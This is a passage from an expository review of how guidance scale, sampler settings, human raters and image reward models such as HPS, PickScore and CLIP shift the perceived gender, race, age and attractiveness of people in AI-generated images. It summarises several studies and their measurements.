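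*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the general effect as a sharpened distribution that concentrates on the dominant kinds of image for a prompt and suppresses rare ones. Real samplers only approximate this distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified case exactly. In its model, images for a prompt form several clusters equally far from a centre, while images made without a prompt form one cluster around that centre. Guidance pushes the prompted clusters farther out, which exaggerates their features. It also concentrates the output around the image the generator would make from starting noise of exactly zero.

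This concentration resembles truncation because zero is the average of the starting noise. It has a mathematical limit, and Pfrommer and colleagues found only a limited collapse in large image generators. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an early shift that suppresses the weaker clusters and a late contraction that reduces variety within the surviving ones. The early shift could lower a small group's share, while the late contraction would make its remaining members look more alike.

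In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered two general measures of variety, as expected. Neither measure counts the people in the images, so tests of representation have to label them.

### Separating model bias from guidance bias

Kim and colleagues studied 33 occupations and split the gap between a group's share of the images and its target share into two parts. Model bias is the gap at a reference guidance scale, and guidance bias is the change in share when the user moves away from that scale. If the target is 50 percent women, and a model produces 40 percent at the reference scale and 30 percent at the user's setting, model bias and guidance bias each account for 10 points of the 20-point gap.

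One study tested three publicly released generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, at five guidance scales each. For every occupation and scale, the researchers generated 100 images with each of three seeds and used CLIP to label perceived gender. On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest female shares averaged 15.9 percentage points as the scale varied from 1 to 5.

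Guidance scale also affected the gender balance of images from models already corrected for gender bias. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been adjusted towards equal gender shares at a scale of 7.5. Across scales from 2.5 to 12.5, the female share varied by 19.3 points in the version corrected by fine-tuning and by 13.2 points in the version corrected by editing selected weights. An audit at only the default scale would miss this variation. Varying the scale at random during fine-tuning reduced the 19.3-point range to 12.0 points, but it raised the average distance from equal shares from 14.1 to 16.5 points. The same approach did not help the version corrected by editing weights.

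The paper's method, StayFair, changes the prediction made without a prompt. It shifts the numerical representation of the empty prompt along a male–female direction until the group shares change as little as possible across guidance scales. This reduced the ranges to 9.4 and 7.6 points in the two corrected models, and to 8.4 points on FLUX.2. FLUX.2 was still unbalanced because StayFair leaves the model bias in place. At each occupation's worst scale, the female share was 36 points from equality on average.

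### Which group guidance favours

Guidance does not always favour the majority. To isolate its effect, Kim and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the red share ranging from 20 to 80 percent depending on the digit. Without guidance, the red shares in the output stayed within 2 percentage points of the training shares. As they raised the guidance scale, the shares moved apart, and about two thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest settings. Tests that begin at a high scale can therefore miss most of the change.

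They then steered a single model with separate classifiers trained on opposite colour mixes, and the shares moved in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that the direction of the shift depends on what the guidance signal favours, which need not be the larger group.

The occupation tests fit this explanation. Guidance pushes images away from what the model produces without a prompt, and on FLUX.2 that output appears to lean female. The turning point was about 63 percent women. In occupations below it, the share of women tended to fall as the guidance scale rose, even in some where women were the majority. Kim and colleagues compared the results with US workforce statistics and found that guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2 percent of cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6 percent for mostly female ones. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men,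 the turning point moved to 50 percent.

Results for race were less consistent. On Stable Diffusion 3, guidance increased the majority's share and reduced a minority's for "author", but did the reverse for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", it increased the shares of two groups. Group size alone therefore did not predict whether guidance would reduce a group's share.

### Other sampler settings

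Settings other than guidance can also change the mix of generated images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied how they generated images. They measured the share of images that matched a stereotype or a built-in association, such as a particular background colour for a particular digit. On simple digit images, that share rose with the guidance scale. It was below its level in the training data at low scales with few sampling steps and above it at high scales, so the same model could appear to reduce or amplify bias.

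In a test with ten digits and ten background colours, strong guidance made bright colours more common but eliminated grey, the colour associated with the digit 9. Grey lies at the centre of the colour range, close to the average that guidance pushes away from, whereas truncation would pull towards such an average. A "typical" image under guidance is therefore one that strongly indicates its prompt, and may be far from the average of everything the model can draw.

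The number of generation steps also affected the gender balance. Roos and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" using between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps rose, the share of lawyers labelled male increased from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, and the remaining share fell by about three quarters, from 5.1 to 1.3 percent. The average score on HPSv2, a version of the Human Preference Score, stopped rising after relatively few steps, while the male share continued to increase. A developer could therefore have stopped earlier and kept more images of women without lowering the score.

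Roos and colleagues suggest that numerical errors in short runs push some images away from the most common outcomes, but they did not test this directly. Their experiment with real face photographs is also hard to interpret. The text gives the training association between age and gender as 95 percent, but some figure captions give 99.5 percent, and which figure is used affects whether a result counts as amplification. The lawyer result avoids this problem because it compares settings only with each other, not with the training share.

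A generator therefore has no single raw share for a prompt. Any figure needs to be reported with the guidance scale, sampler, number of steps and rules for discarding images before counting. Roos and colleagues removed pictures without a clearly visible face, and Kim and colleagues removed those whose gender label had low confidence. If images of one group fail such checks more often, the measurement itself selects against that group.

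### Auditing many guidance scales

Checking every setting by generating thousands of images is slow. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to speed this up with causal abstraction. This technique replaces a detailed process with a simpler model that should produce the same results for a chosen intervention, in this case a change in the guidance scale.

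Rahman and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1,000 seeds for each of three prompts and decoded a picture at each of its 50 steps. They used CLIP to score how masculine the person in each picture appeared, from 0 to 1. They then trained a small neural network on 800 of the seeds, at six guidance scales, to predict how this score changes during generation, and tested it on the other 200 seeds at eight new scales. In 18 of the 24 combinations of prompt and scale, the predicted final scores differed from the real ones by no more than they would expect from resampling the real scores. Each prediction took 0.26 seconds instead of 5.04, which is 19.4 times faster.

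They used the network to check whether the average score stayed within 0.10 of the 0.5 midpoint at every audited scale. The table gives the estimated range for the largest gap.

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468 | 0.162–0.263 | Fails |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506 | 0.338–0.439 | Fails |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168 | 0.041–0.142 | Inconclusive |

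StayFair helped considerably with lawyers, whose images leaned masculine, and only slightly with librarians, whose images leaned feminine. These failures are large enough that they would remain even if the network were modestly wrong. The scientist result is less certain because, at a scale of 20, the predicted and real score distributions for that prompt differed by 0.093, close to the maximum allowed, and the ranges in the table account only for sampling error.

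The time saving also excludes the time spent building the network, which required thousands of complete generation runs for each prompt. The method best suits an auditor who wants to examine many scales for a few prompts. For a single setting, generating the images directly is simpler and avoids the approximation.

### From sampler settings to selection

Truncation and guidance shift a generator's output towards typical images. The experiments show that the candidate pool may already have lost members of a group before selection starts. They cannot show whether a particular filter or scoring model would reject one group more often, because truncation and guidance do not choose among finished images.

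Losses from guidance and filtering multiply. In the guidance example, women's share of doctors fell from 25 to 14 percent. If a quality filter then kept images of women at two thirds of the rate for men, their share would fall to about 10 percent. An auditor who used the guided images as the baseline would see only the second loss. Generating a comparison set with weaker guidance would help reveal the first.

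Maluleke and colleagues also combined 3,000 untruncated images from the three FairFace generators and ranked them using 54,000 comparisons by human raters. About a third of the images showed people labelled white, and another third showed people labelled Black. In the top quarter of the ranking, 48.4 percent showed people labelled white and 26.3 percent showed people labelled Black. A filter that kept only that quarter would have kept about 36 percent of the white faces and 19 percent of the Black faces.

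Workers could not determine the race of 41 percent of faces in the bottom quarter, which complicates the comparison. But even if every face of undetermined race in the whole ranking had been white, the selection rate for white faces would still have been about 27 percent.

Some of the gap remained when raters compared real photographs. In 1,700 comparisons between photographs of Black and white people, raters favoured the white person's photograph 55.2 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The photographs may have differed in quality, or the raters may have favoured white faces. Maluleke and colleagues did not record the raters' demographics, so they could not test whether raters favoured faces of their own race.

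## Tests of human raters and scoring models

Raters in Maluleke and colleagues' study tended to prefer photographs of white people, but differences in image quality may partly explain this. To show that a criterion itself favours some people, a researcher has to hold quality constant while varying the people pictured.

### Attractive faces and human rankings

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people tend to judge an image as better when they find its face attractive. They recruited 51 participants through the online research platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. The instructions described all the images as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a generator trained on that collection. Some participants ranked the images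 by "image fidelity/quality" and the rest by "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main test left out the generated faces, so flaws in them cannot explain its result. For the two real photographs in each set, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked one from that of the higher-ranked one. They averaged these differences for each participant, so that one person's 20 answers did not count as 20 independent observations. They then tested whether the averages tended to be above zero.

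The averages tended to be above zero under both instructions. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if attractiveness and ranking were unrelated, was 0.0018 for participants who ranked by quality and 0.0006 for those who ranked by aesthetic preference. Asking people to judge quality instead of aesthetic preference weakened the link (p = 0.028) but did not remove it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these results, but p-values do not measure how large the effect is.

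Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so putting a face first may have led them to rate it more highly. The other ratings offer a partial check. If ranking a face first had raised every later rating, familiarity should have risen too, but it had no significant link to rank. Trustworthiness had a weaker link to rank than attractiveness did. The real photographs could also have differed in sharpness, although none were labeled as blurry in CelebA-HQ.

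The test compared faces by attractiveness, not by race or gender. The bias would lower a group's share only if raters found that group's images less attractive on average. They might do so because of their own tastes or because the generator draws the group less flatteringly.

### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards collect similar choices. On LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees one image from each of two generators and picks a favourite. The site turns these picks into Elo ratings, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. People who use the leaderboard to choose a generator are also choosing the mix of faces it produces.

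Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and generated faces. Both started at 1,500 points, and the researchers averaged the final ratings over 10,000 random orderings of the matches. They ran the simulation twice, with the more attractive faces among the real photographs in one run and among the generated faces in the other.

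| Pairing | Average attractiveness, real and generated | Final Elo rating, real and generated |
|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones | 34.1 and 67.9 | 1,438 and 1,562 |
| More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | 63.5 and 53.7 | 1,506 and 1,494 |

The generated faces led by about 124 points, which corresponds to winning two matches in three under the standard Elo formula. In the reverse pairing, the real photographs led by only 12 points, which corresponds to winning about 52 percent of matches. The two leads are not directly comparable, because the attractiveness gap was 34 points in one pairing and 10 in the other. Even so, the generated faces lost their lead when they were less attractive than the real ones, so their success in the first pairing probably had little to do with image quality.

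The researchers built these matches so that attractiveness would differ, whereas a real leaderboard compares whatever images two generators return. Mannering and colleagues therefore present the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable to this bias. It does not measure how much any existing leaderboard is distorted.

### Choices recorded in preference datasets

Reward models learn from far larger sets of choices. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, examined HPDv2, the dataset behind version 2.0 of the Human Preference Score, and Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. A language model extracted gender, ethnicity and activity from the captions, and three vision-language models labelled the people in the images. The researchers kept comparisons involving any of 42 activities, such as baking, fishing or reading, which left 28,783 from HPDv2 and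 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

The gender comparison used pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. HPDv2 had usable pairs for 26 activities, and annotators chose the man's image more often in 18. Pick-a-Pic had usable pairs for 18 activities, and users chose the woman's image more often in 11.

These counts are limited evidence of a gender preference. If annotators had no preference and each activity was equally likely to favour men or women, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48 percent of the time. The HPDv2 result therefore suggests a lean towards men, while the Pick-a-Pic result is compatible with no lean. The counts also ignore how many pairs each activity had and how one-sided the choices were. The paired images could differ in quality as well as gender, so some of the wins may have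 nothing to do with gender.

Cai and colleagues report that, on ethnicity, both datasets strongly favour White people (43.3 percent in HPDv2 and 40.1 percent in Pick-a-Pic), followed by East Asian and Indian people. These percentages appear to be shares of images rather than the rate at which an image of a White person beat an image of someone else. If 43 percent of the images offered to annotators showed White people, a 43 percent share of the chosen images would reflect no preference. Without the share among the images offered, the figures cannot be used to separate the annotators' preferences from the generators' tendency to depict White people.

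Some groups rarely appear in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. Southeast Asian people account for 1.4 percent in HPDv2 and 0.2 percent in Pick-a-Pic. A reward model trained on either dataset has few examples of how people judge images of that group, so its scores for those images depend heavily on what it learned from faces from other groups.

### How a matched-image test works

A reward model always gives the same score to the same image and prompt, which makes it easier to test than a person. Researchers can pair one prompt with a set of images that differ mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person shown, then compare the scores. If the images are equally good and match the prompt equally well, a consistent gap in scores must come from the person's appearance.

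Abdel Magid and colleagues ran this test on PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP, using three existing collections of matched images. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people at work in different occupations, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and settings. The prompts were phrases such as "A photo of a trustworthy person" or "A photo of a nurse". Many of the adjectives, such as "competent", "wealthy", "dishonest" and "meek", came from psychological research on stereotypes.

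They analysed the scores in two ways. One was a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic contributes to the score:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

The last coefficient, β₃, captures gaps that depend on the combination of gender and race, such as a gender gap that is wider among Black people than among White people. The researchers rescaled the scores for each reward model and collection to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a gender gap of −0.3 means that images of women score 0.3 standard deviations below images of men for that prompt.

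In the other analysis, the researchers ranked the images within each matched set from highest to lowest score, then averaged the ranks for each race. Ranks ignore the size of a gap, so a group that always scores slightly lower gets the same rank as one that always scores much lower. They are informative about strict best-of-N, but the regression is more informative about softmax selection and resampling.

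### Scores by race and occupation

HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, and they ranked White men above White women. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that both models also scored White people higher for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so stereotypes about the prompt word alone do not explain the rankings.

VQAScore behaved differently, ranking images of White people above those of Black people when the prompt was positive and below them when it was negative. A developer who used it to pick the best image for "a photo of a dishonest person" would tend to get more Black faces, so being selected more often does not always benefit a group. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last, although the gaps for CLIP, PickScore and VQAScore were smaller than those for HPS and ImageReward.

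On average across the five models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps named an occupation. Women scored higher for "nurse" and "receptionist", for example, and men scored higher for "handyman". Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the gaps with US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on the share of women employed in each occupation. Male faces tended to score higher for mostly male occupations, and female faces for mostly female ones.

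Male faces also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but female faces did not score higher in mostly male ones. Selecting images with these scores would tend to exaggerate existing imbalances in many jobs, for example by reducing the share of men in images of nurses.

The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace, probably because CausalFace images give a scoring model little but a face to compare with a word like "nurse". SocialCounterfactuals images also contain clues about the person's job, such as scrubs or a hospital ward. Most candidate images for an occupation prompt contain such clues, so the CausalFace results probably overstate the gap that would occur in real image selection.

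The images in a set also can't be matched perfectly. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that they can differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and that race has no clear definition that would let a researcher change it alone. Some prompts may be unlike those in the reward models' training data, and a model can score unfamiliar input erratically. Testing many prompts at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would also flag about one in twenty by chance. The consistency of the racial rankings across collections and prompts is therefore better evidence than any single significant gap.

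A matched set of images tests the scoring model alone, so it can miss part of what happens when that model scores a particular generator's images. The generator may draw some groups with more distorted hands or blurrier faces, and a selection step would react to those flaws, but matching removes such differences by design.

### Tests on images from one generator

Cai and colleagues tested scoring models on images from FLUX, a family of openly available generators. They prompted it with sentences such as "An East Asian woman is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen", covering seven ethnic groups and 42 activities, and made 100 images for each prompt. They scored the images against a version of the prompt that said "person" instead of "woman" or "man". A neutral scoring model would give images of women and men the same average score.

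The table shows the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. A positive number means that men scored higher.

| Scoring model | Average gap | Range across the seven ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | −0.13 (East Asian) to +0.03 (White) |
| HPS version 2.0 | +0.60 | +0.48 (East Asian) to +0.73 (Black) |
| HPS version 2.1 | −0.10 | −0.30 (East Asian) to +0.03 (Black) |
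| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.35 (Latino) to +0.15 (Indian) |

The gap for HPS version 2.0 is large enough to matter in practice. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of men and women, and scores within each gender are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 0.6 would then reduce women's share from 50 percent to about 35 percent under strict best-of-4. If scores for a single prompt vary less, the same gap would reduce women's share further, so the change in shares cannot be calculated from the gap without knowing the spread.

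CLIP was the starting point for the other three models, so each one's difference from CLIP shows the effect of training on human choices. Training shifted HPS version 2.0 by 0.68 standard deviations in favour of men, a clear effect in the same direction as the choices in HPDv2. The average gaps for PickScore and HPS version 2.1 did not differ significantly from CLIP's. Cai and colleagues describe PickScore's lean towards women as consistent with its training data, but the model may have leaned that way before it was trained on Pick-a-Pic. They could not compare HPS version 2.1 with its training data, because its developers have not released the data.

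The higher-scoring gender changed between HPS 2.0 and HPS 2.1. An audit of one release therefore gives little assurance about the next, even when the version numbers are close.

To study ethnicity, the researchers scored images of all seven groups against "A person is baking cookies" and similar prompts. They converted the average scores into shares with a softmax, the rule described earlier for choosing among images. A model with no preference would give each group 14.3 percent. Under HPS version 2.0, images of White people got the lowest share, about 10.1 percent, and images of Middle Eastern people got the highest, 17.4 percent. HPS version 2.1 scored images of Latino people highest and images of Black people lowest. PickScore scored images of East Asian people highest and images of Indian people lowest.

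These shares summarise scores and do not measure what a selection step would keep. Strict best-of-N could turn the same gaps into much larger changes. The diversity index calculated from the shares was about 0.85 for all four scoring models, close to the maximum of 0.857 for seven groups, but it also depends on the softmax.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people highest, but neither version of HPS did so in the FLUX test. The images and prompts may explain the difference. CausalFace consists of faces that differ in little besides the characteristics under test, whereas the prompt "An Indian person is baking" can lead FLUX to change the clothes, the kitchen and the lighting along with the person. Because HPS scores the whole picture, matched images better isolate the person's effect on the score, but the FLUX images are more like those a FLUX user would select from.

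FLUX's images also contained some errors. Three annotators checked 100 of them. At least two agreed that the image showed the intended attributes in 97 cases, and all three agreed in 77. Errors at that rate could obscure a small ethnic gap but could hardly produce the gap of 0.6 between men and women.

### Editing one facial feature at a time

Mannering and colleagues changed individual features of the same face rather than comparing different people. They took 100 CelebA-HQ photographs and used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken each of the collection's 40 labelled attributes, including "Young", "Chubby", "Male" and "Attractive". They edited each photograph at four random strengths per attribute, producing 16,000 images. They then scored the images with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between edit strength and score. A correlation of 1 would mean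 that the score rose in a perfect straight line as edit strength increased, and 0 would mean that there was no straight-line relationship.

The researchers added MPS, another reward model trained on human choices, and used CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor as comparisons.

| Scoring model | Strongest attribute | Other strong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Attractive, 0.64 | Young, 0.56; Oval Face, 0.55 |
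| HPS version 2.1 | Attractive, 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58; Oval Face, 0.49 |
| HPS version 3 | Attractive, 0.52 | Oval Face, 0.47; Chubby, −0.45 |
| MPS | Attractive, 0.49 | Pointy Nose, 0.49; Chubby, −0.46 |
| ImageReward | Narrow Eyes, −0.39 | Wearing Necklace, −0.34; Attractive, 0.30 |
| CLIP | Heavy Makeup, −0.33 | Bushy Eyebrows, 0.33; Male, 0.28 |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | Blond Hair, 0.37 | Pointy Nose, 0.35; Mustache, −0.31 |

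"Attractive" was the strongest attribute for four of the five preference models, which are trained on human choices, and for neither comparison model. Several of the preference models started from CLIP, so the pattern probably arose when developers trained them on those choices. This fits the user study, where people ranked faces higher when they found them attractive.

ImageReward fits the pattern less well, and its annotators' instructions put the least weight on personal taste. The annotators also described and rated each image before ranking it, which may have kept their attention on quality. Although its scores had a weaker link with attractiveness, ImageReward was still one of the two models that ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest in the matched-image tests. The "Narrow Eyes" label may overlap with perceived race, so its negative correlation in the table could be relevant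 to that ranking, but neither study tested the connection.

PickScore rose with the attributes "Young" and "Wearing Lipstick", so a developer who used it to select portraits would probably keep fewer of older people. CLIP scores fell with heavy makeup and lipstick and rose with "Male", but in the FLUX test they were slightly higher for women. As with HPS, the direction of the gender difference in CLIP scores appears to depend on the images and captions.

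To check the caption's influence, Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, a caption that named the edited attribute, and a detailed description written by a language model. The detailed descriptions usually weakened the link with attractiveness but removed it only for ImageReward. This bias may therefore be stronger with vague prompts than with specific ones.

Editing a face to look more "attractive" can also make it look younger or smooth its skin, and the editing model may edit some features better than others. The researchers therefore also scored unedited photographs, using HPS version 3 because its training data included real images as well as generated ones. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and a second collection with numerical beauty ratings.

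They also used LASSO, a form of regression that removes weak predictors as a penalty increases. "Attractive" was the last of the 40 attributes to drop out, at a penalty of 0.63. The second-to-last, "Wearing Hat", dropped out at 0.25.

A correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in scores, but it could still affect a group's share. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the images, people rate its faces half a standard deviation lower in attractiveness, and nothing else about its images affects the score. The group's average score would be about 0.18 standard deviations lower. With normally distributed scores and a cut-off of 1, its share would fall from 10 to about 7.8 percent. Later experiments test score adjustments meant to remove this dependence on attractiveness.

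The bias can also outweigh visible flaws. Mannering and colleagues show an attractive face made by Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, beside an unattractive one made by OpenAI's much newer GPT-Image-2. The Stable Diffusion image has misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, yet ImageReward, PickScore, HPS version 2.1 and MPS all gave it the higher score. This is one chosen pair, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

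### Why a balanced generator can score worse

All of these tests score individual images. Developers also average scores over many images to compare generators, and a biased score then lowers the average of a generator that represents groups evenly. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) analyses this problem for CLIP, which converts the prompt and the image into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely they point in the same direction.

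Suppose images of men score an average of m for the prompt "doctor", images of women score an average of f, and a generator draws men in a fraction p of its images. Its average score is

pm + (1 − p)f

If m is higher than f, this average rises steadily with p and is highest when every doctor is a man. A balanced generator scores halfway between an all-male and an all-female one, even if all three produce equally good images of doctors. A developer who chose the generator with the highest average would therefore choose the all-male one.

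Kuchlous and colleagues also show that this can be prevented if the score is multiaccurate, meaning that its average error for every group is at most a small number α. If images of each group truly match the prompt equally well on average, the scores of any two generators can then differ by at most 2α, whatever mix of people they depict. Checking for multiaccuracy requires trusted ratings of how well images of each group match the prompt, which a researcher could collect from people for a fixed test set.

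Comparing text embeddings is a quicker way to look for signs of bias. In CLIP, the embedding of "firefighter" had a similarity of 0.971 to "male firefighter" and 0.919 to "female firefighter". For "nurse", the similarities were 0.951 to the male version and 0.973 to the female one. Nine of the 12 occupations tested were closer to the male version, including "teacher" and "librarian", although more women than men work in both jobs in the United States. The researchers prove that such a difference carries over to image scores if each image's embedding is very close to that of its description. Real embeddings may not meet this condition, so the result should also be tested with images.

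For that test, they collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored the whole set against both words.

| Prompt | Average score, men | Average score, women |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 |

Using the same photographs for both prompts is a useful control, because men would have scored higher both times if their pictures had simply been better. But the photographs of men and women were not matched, so clothing could explain part of the reversal if more of the women wore uniforms that people associate with nursing.

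Kuchlous and colleagues report that an all-male set of doctors and an all-female set of nurses score more than 5 percent higher than balanced sets. The averages in the table show smaller advantages, about 1.3 percent for doctors and 3.8 percent for nurses. Differences this small can still decide a close comparison between two generators. When individual images are selected, the effect of the gender gap depends on how much scores vary between images. If the standard deviation of scores for "doctor" were 0.02, the gap would be a full standard deviation and would strongly affect who remained, but if it were 0.1, the gap would be only a fifth of a standard deviation.

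Biased text embeddings can also affect the candidate pool, because many generators receive the prompt as an embedding. The researchers trained a small diffusion model on equal numbers of men and women for each word, but used word embeddings in which "nurse" lay closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Women made up 59.6 percent of 109 usable images of nurses and 44.6 percent of 130 images of philosophers, compared with 50.4 percent for "person". This is modest evidence, since the nurse result is about two standard errors from an even split and the philosopher result is little more than one. If the effect holds, using CLIP both to guide a generator and to score its images could push a group's share in the same direction twice.

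The simplest remedy tested, called subclass-score, changes the text used for scoring. It compares each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeps the higher score. An image of a woman then no longer loses points because "doctor" lies closer to "male doctor" than to "female doctor". In tests, the average score stayed roughly constant as the proportion of men changed. The method still fails if images of women match "female doctor" less closely than images of men match "male doctor". It also needs someone to list the groups in advance, and it would score a person outside those groups against the nearest listed label.

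## Experiments that optimise images for a score

The tests so far compared scores for people already in the pictures. Optimising an image for a score can also change the person in it. Several teams have measured how often this happens and which groups gain or lose representation.

### How the two methods work

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would change if any part of an image changed slightly. With a one-step generator, the program can easily trace this calculation back to the starting noise. The result, called the gradient, is the direction in which to adjust the noise so that the score rises fastest. ReNO, a method published in 2024, repeats the adjustment many times:

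new noise = old noise + η × gradient of (K + λ × score)

Here η controls the size of each adjustment, and K is a term that keeps the noise similar to the random numbers the generator normally receives. λ controls how much the score counts, and a negative λ lowers the score instead of raising it. The prompt and the generator's weights stay the same throughout.

Fine-tuning uses the gradient to change the generator's weights, so every later image comes from the altered generator. To measure the effect, a researcher has to generate images with both the original and the altered generator, ideally from the same prompts and seeds.

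### Noise optimisation and perceived race

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether ReNO preserves a person's perceived race and gender when the prompt mentions neither. They used prompts for 15 occupations, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", and three one-step generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α.

The experiment needed starting images of many groups, which generators rarely produce from neutral prompts, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce them. They first used FLUX to generate three reference images for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, with prompts that named the group. A program then adjusted random noise to bring the output closer to the reference images, first for 200 steps with a prompt that named only the gender and occupation, then for another 200 with the neutral prompt. When the search succeeded,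 the neutral prompt and the new noise produced, for example, a Black female doctor. ReNO then ran for 100 steps from that noise.

After optimisation for HPS, 89.2 percent of the images that a classifier had first labelled Asian, Black or Latino were labelled White. The figure was 76.1 percent with ImageReward and 36.2 percent with CLIP. The vast majority of images first labelled White kept that label. Perceived gender also changed, with more than 39 percent of images perceived as female becoming male-presenting with ImageReward and more than 26 percent with CLIP.

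These percentages measure how often an image changed, not how much a group's share changed. Suppose 20 percent of a generator's images showed non-White people. If those images changed to show White people at ImageReward's rate, and no images changed the other way, the non-White share would fall to about 5 percent.

The researchers also reversed the reward by setting λ to −1. Asian, Black and Latino images then kept their labels more often, and with HPS and ImageReward more images of other groups became Black. This is an important control because either the term K or any long series of adjustments might push an unusual image back towards what the generator usually draws for "doctor". Both would act whether the score was rising or falling, so they cannot explain why the direction of the reward mattered, though they could still account for part of the 76.1 and 89.2 percent.

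### Weak points in the noise experiment

The artificial starting noise may exaggerate the changes. The search makes the generator produce a person it would rarely produce for that prompt, so a small further adjustment may be enough to change the person. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that the search sometimes failed, particularly for groups that are underrepresented in an occupation, so the groups had unequal numbers of starting images. A stronger test would generate many images from ordinary noise, keep the rare ones that show these underrepresented groups and optimise those.

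In the experiment, one version of CLIP guided the search for noise, another labelled race and gender, and CLIP was also one of the scores being optimised. HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Each label depended on how close the image was, in CLIP's numerical space, to the averages for photographs of real people. Optimisation could therefore move an image closer to the averages for White people without visibly changing the person much.

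This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result. ImageReward builds on a different vision-language model, yet optimising for its score turned about three quarters of non-White images White, and the person visibly changes in the published examples. Having people label a sample of the images would test this directly.

The three rates cannot be used to rank the scores by bias, because the researchers set λ to 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP, and the scores have different scales. CLIP's smaller effect may be partly due to weaker optimisation.

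### Sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues measured sexualisation with separate prompts that named the person's gender and often their race, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The prompts covered 35 everyday objects and actions. A classifier rated each image's sexual content before and after optimisation, and the researchers counted every rating above "neutral".

Optimising for PickScore raised the rate by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 points for images of men. The largest increase for any pairing of score and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. Because a classifier might flag a woman more readily than a man in similar clothes, the researchers also measured exposed skin as a fraction of the visible person. With PickScore, that fraction rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

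Because of this difference, a later safety filter could reduce women's representation. Suppose half the images in a pool show women and half show men, and the classifier flags none of them before optimisation. If the filter removes every image the same classifier flags afterwards, it keeps 81 percent of the images of women and 93 percent of the images of men. Women's share then falls from 50 to about 47 percent, even though the filter's rule does not mention gender.

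### Younger and more female faces

Mannering and colleagues tested both fine-tuning and noise optimisation on faces. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the HPS version 2.1 scores of its images, and a generator trained on CelebA portraits to raise the PickScores of its images. Each model went through three rounds of training, and after every round the researchers generated 5,000 images and estimated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 1, using a model trained on people's ratings of real photographs.

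Average attractiveness rose for both generators. The faces also varied less in attractiveness, partly because many were already near the top of the scale. To examine other changes, the researchers used the same seeds to generate 1,000 faces with the CelebA generator before and after fine-tuning. The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. This supports the finding that optimisation can change perceived race. The experiment used ordinary starting noise and a classifier trained on FairFace, which avoided two weaknesses of the earlier experiment.

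The noise test used ReNO to raise HPS version 2.1 scores for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". It covered 5,000 images from each of three generators, with 20 optimisation steps per image. PixArt-α's images initially followed the prompt, with an average attractiveness of 0.15, but optimisation raised the average to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPS is supposed to reward images that match their prompt, yet its scores rose as the faces moved further from the prompt.

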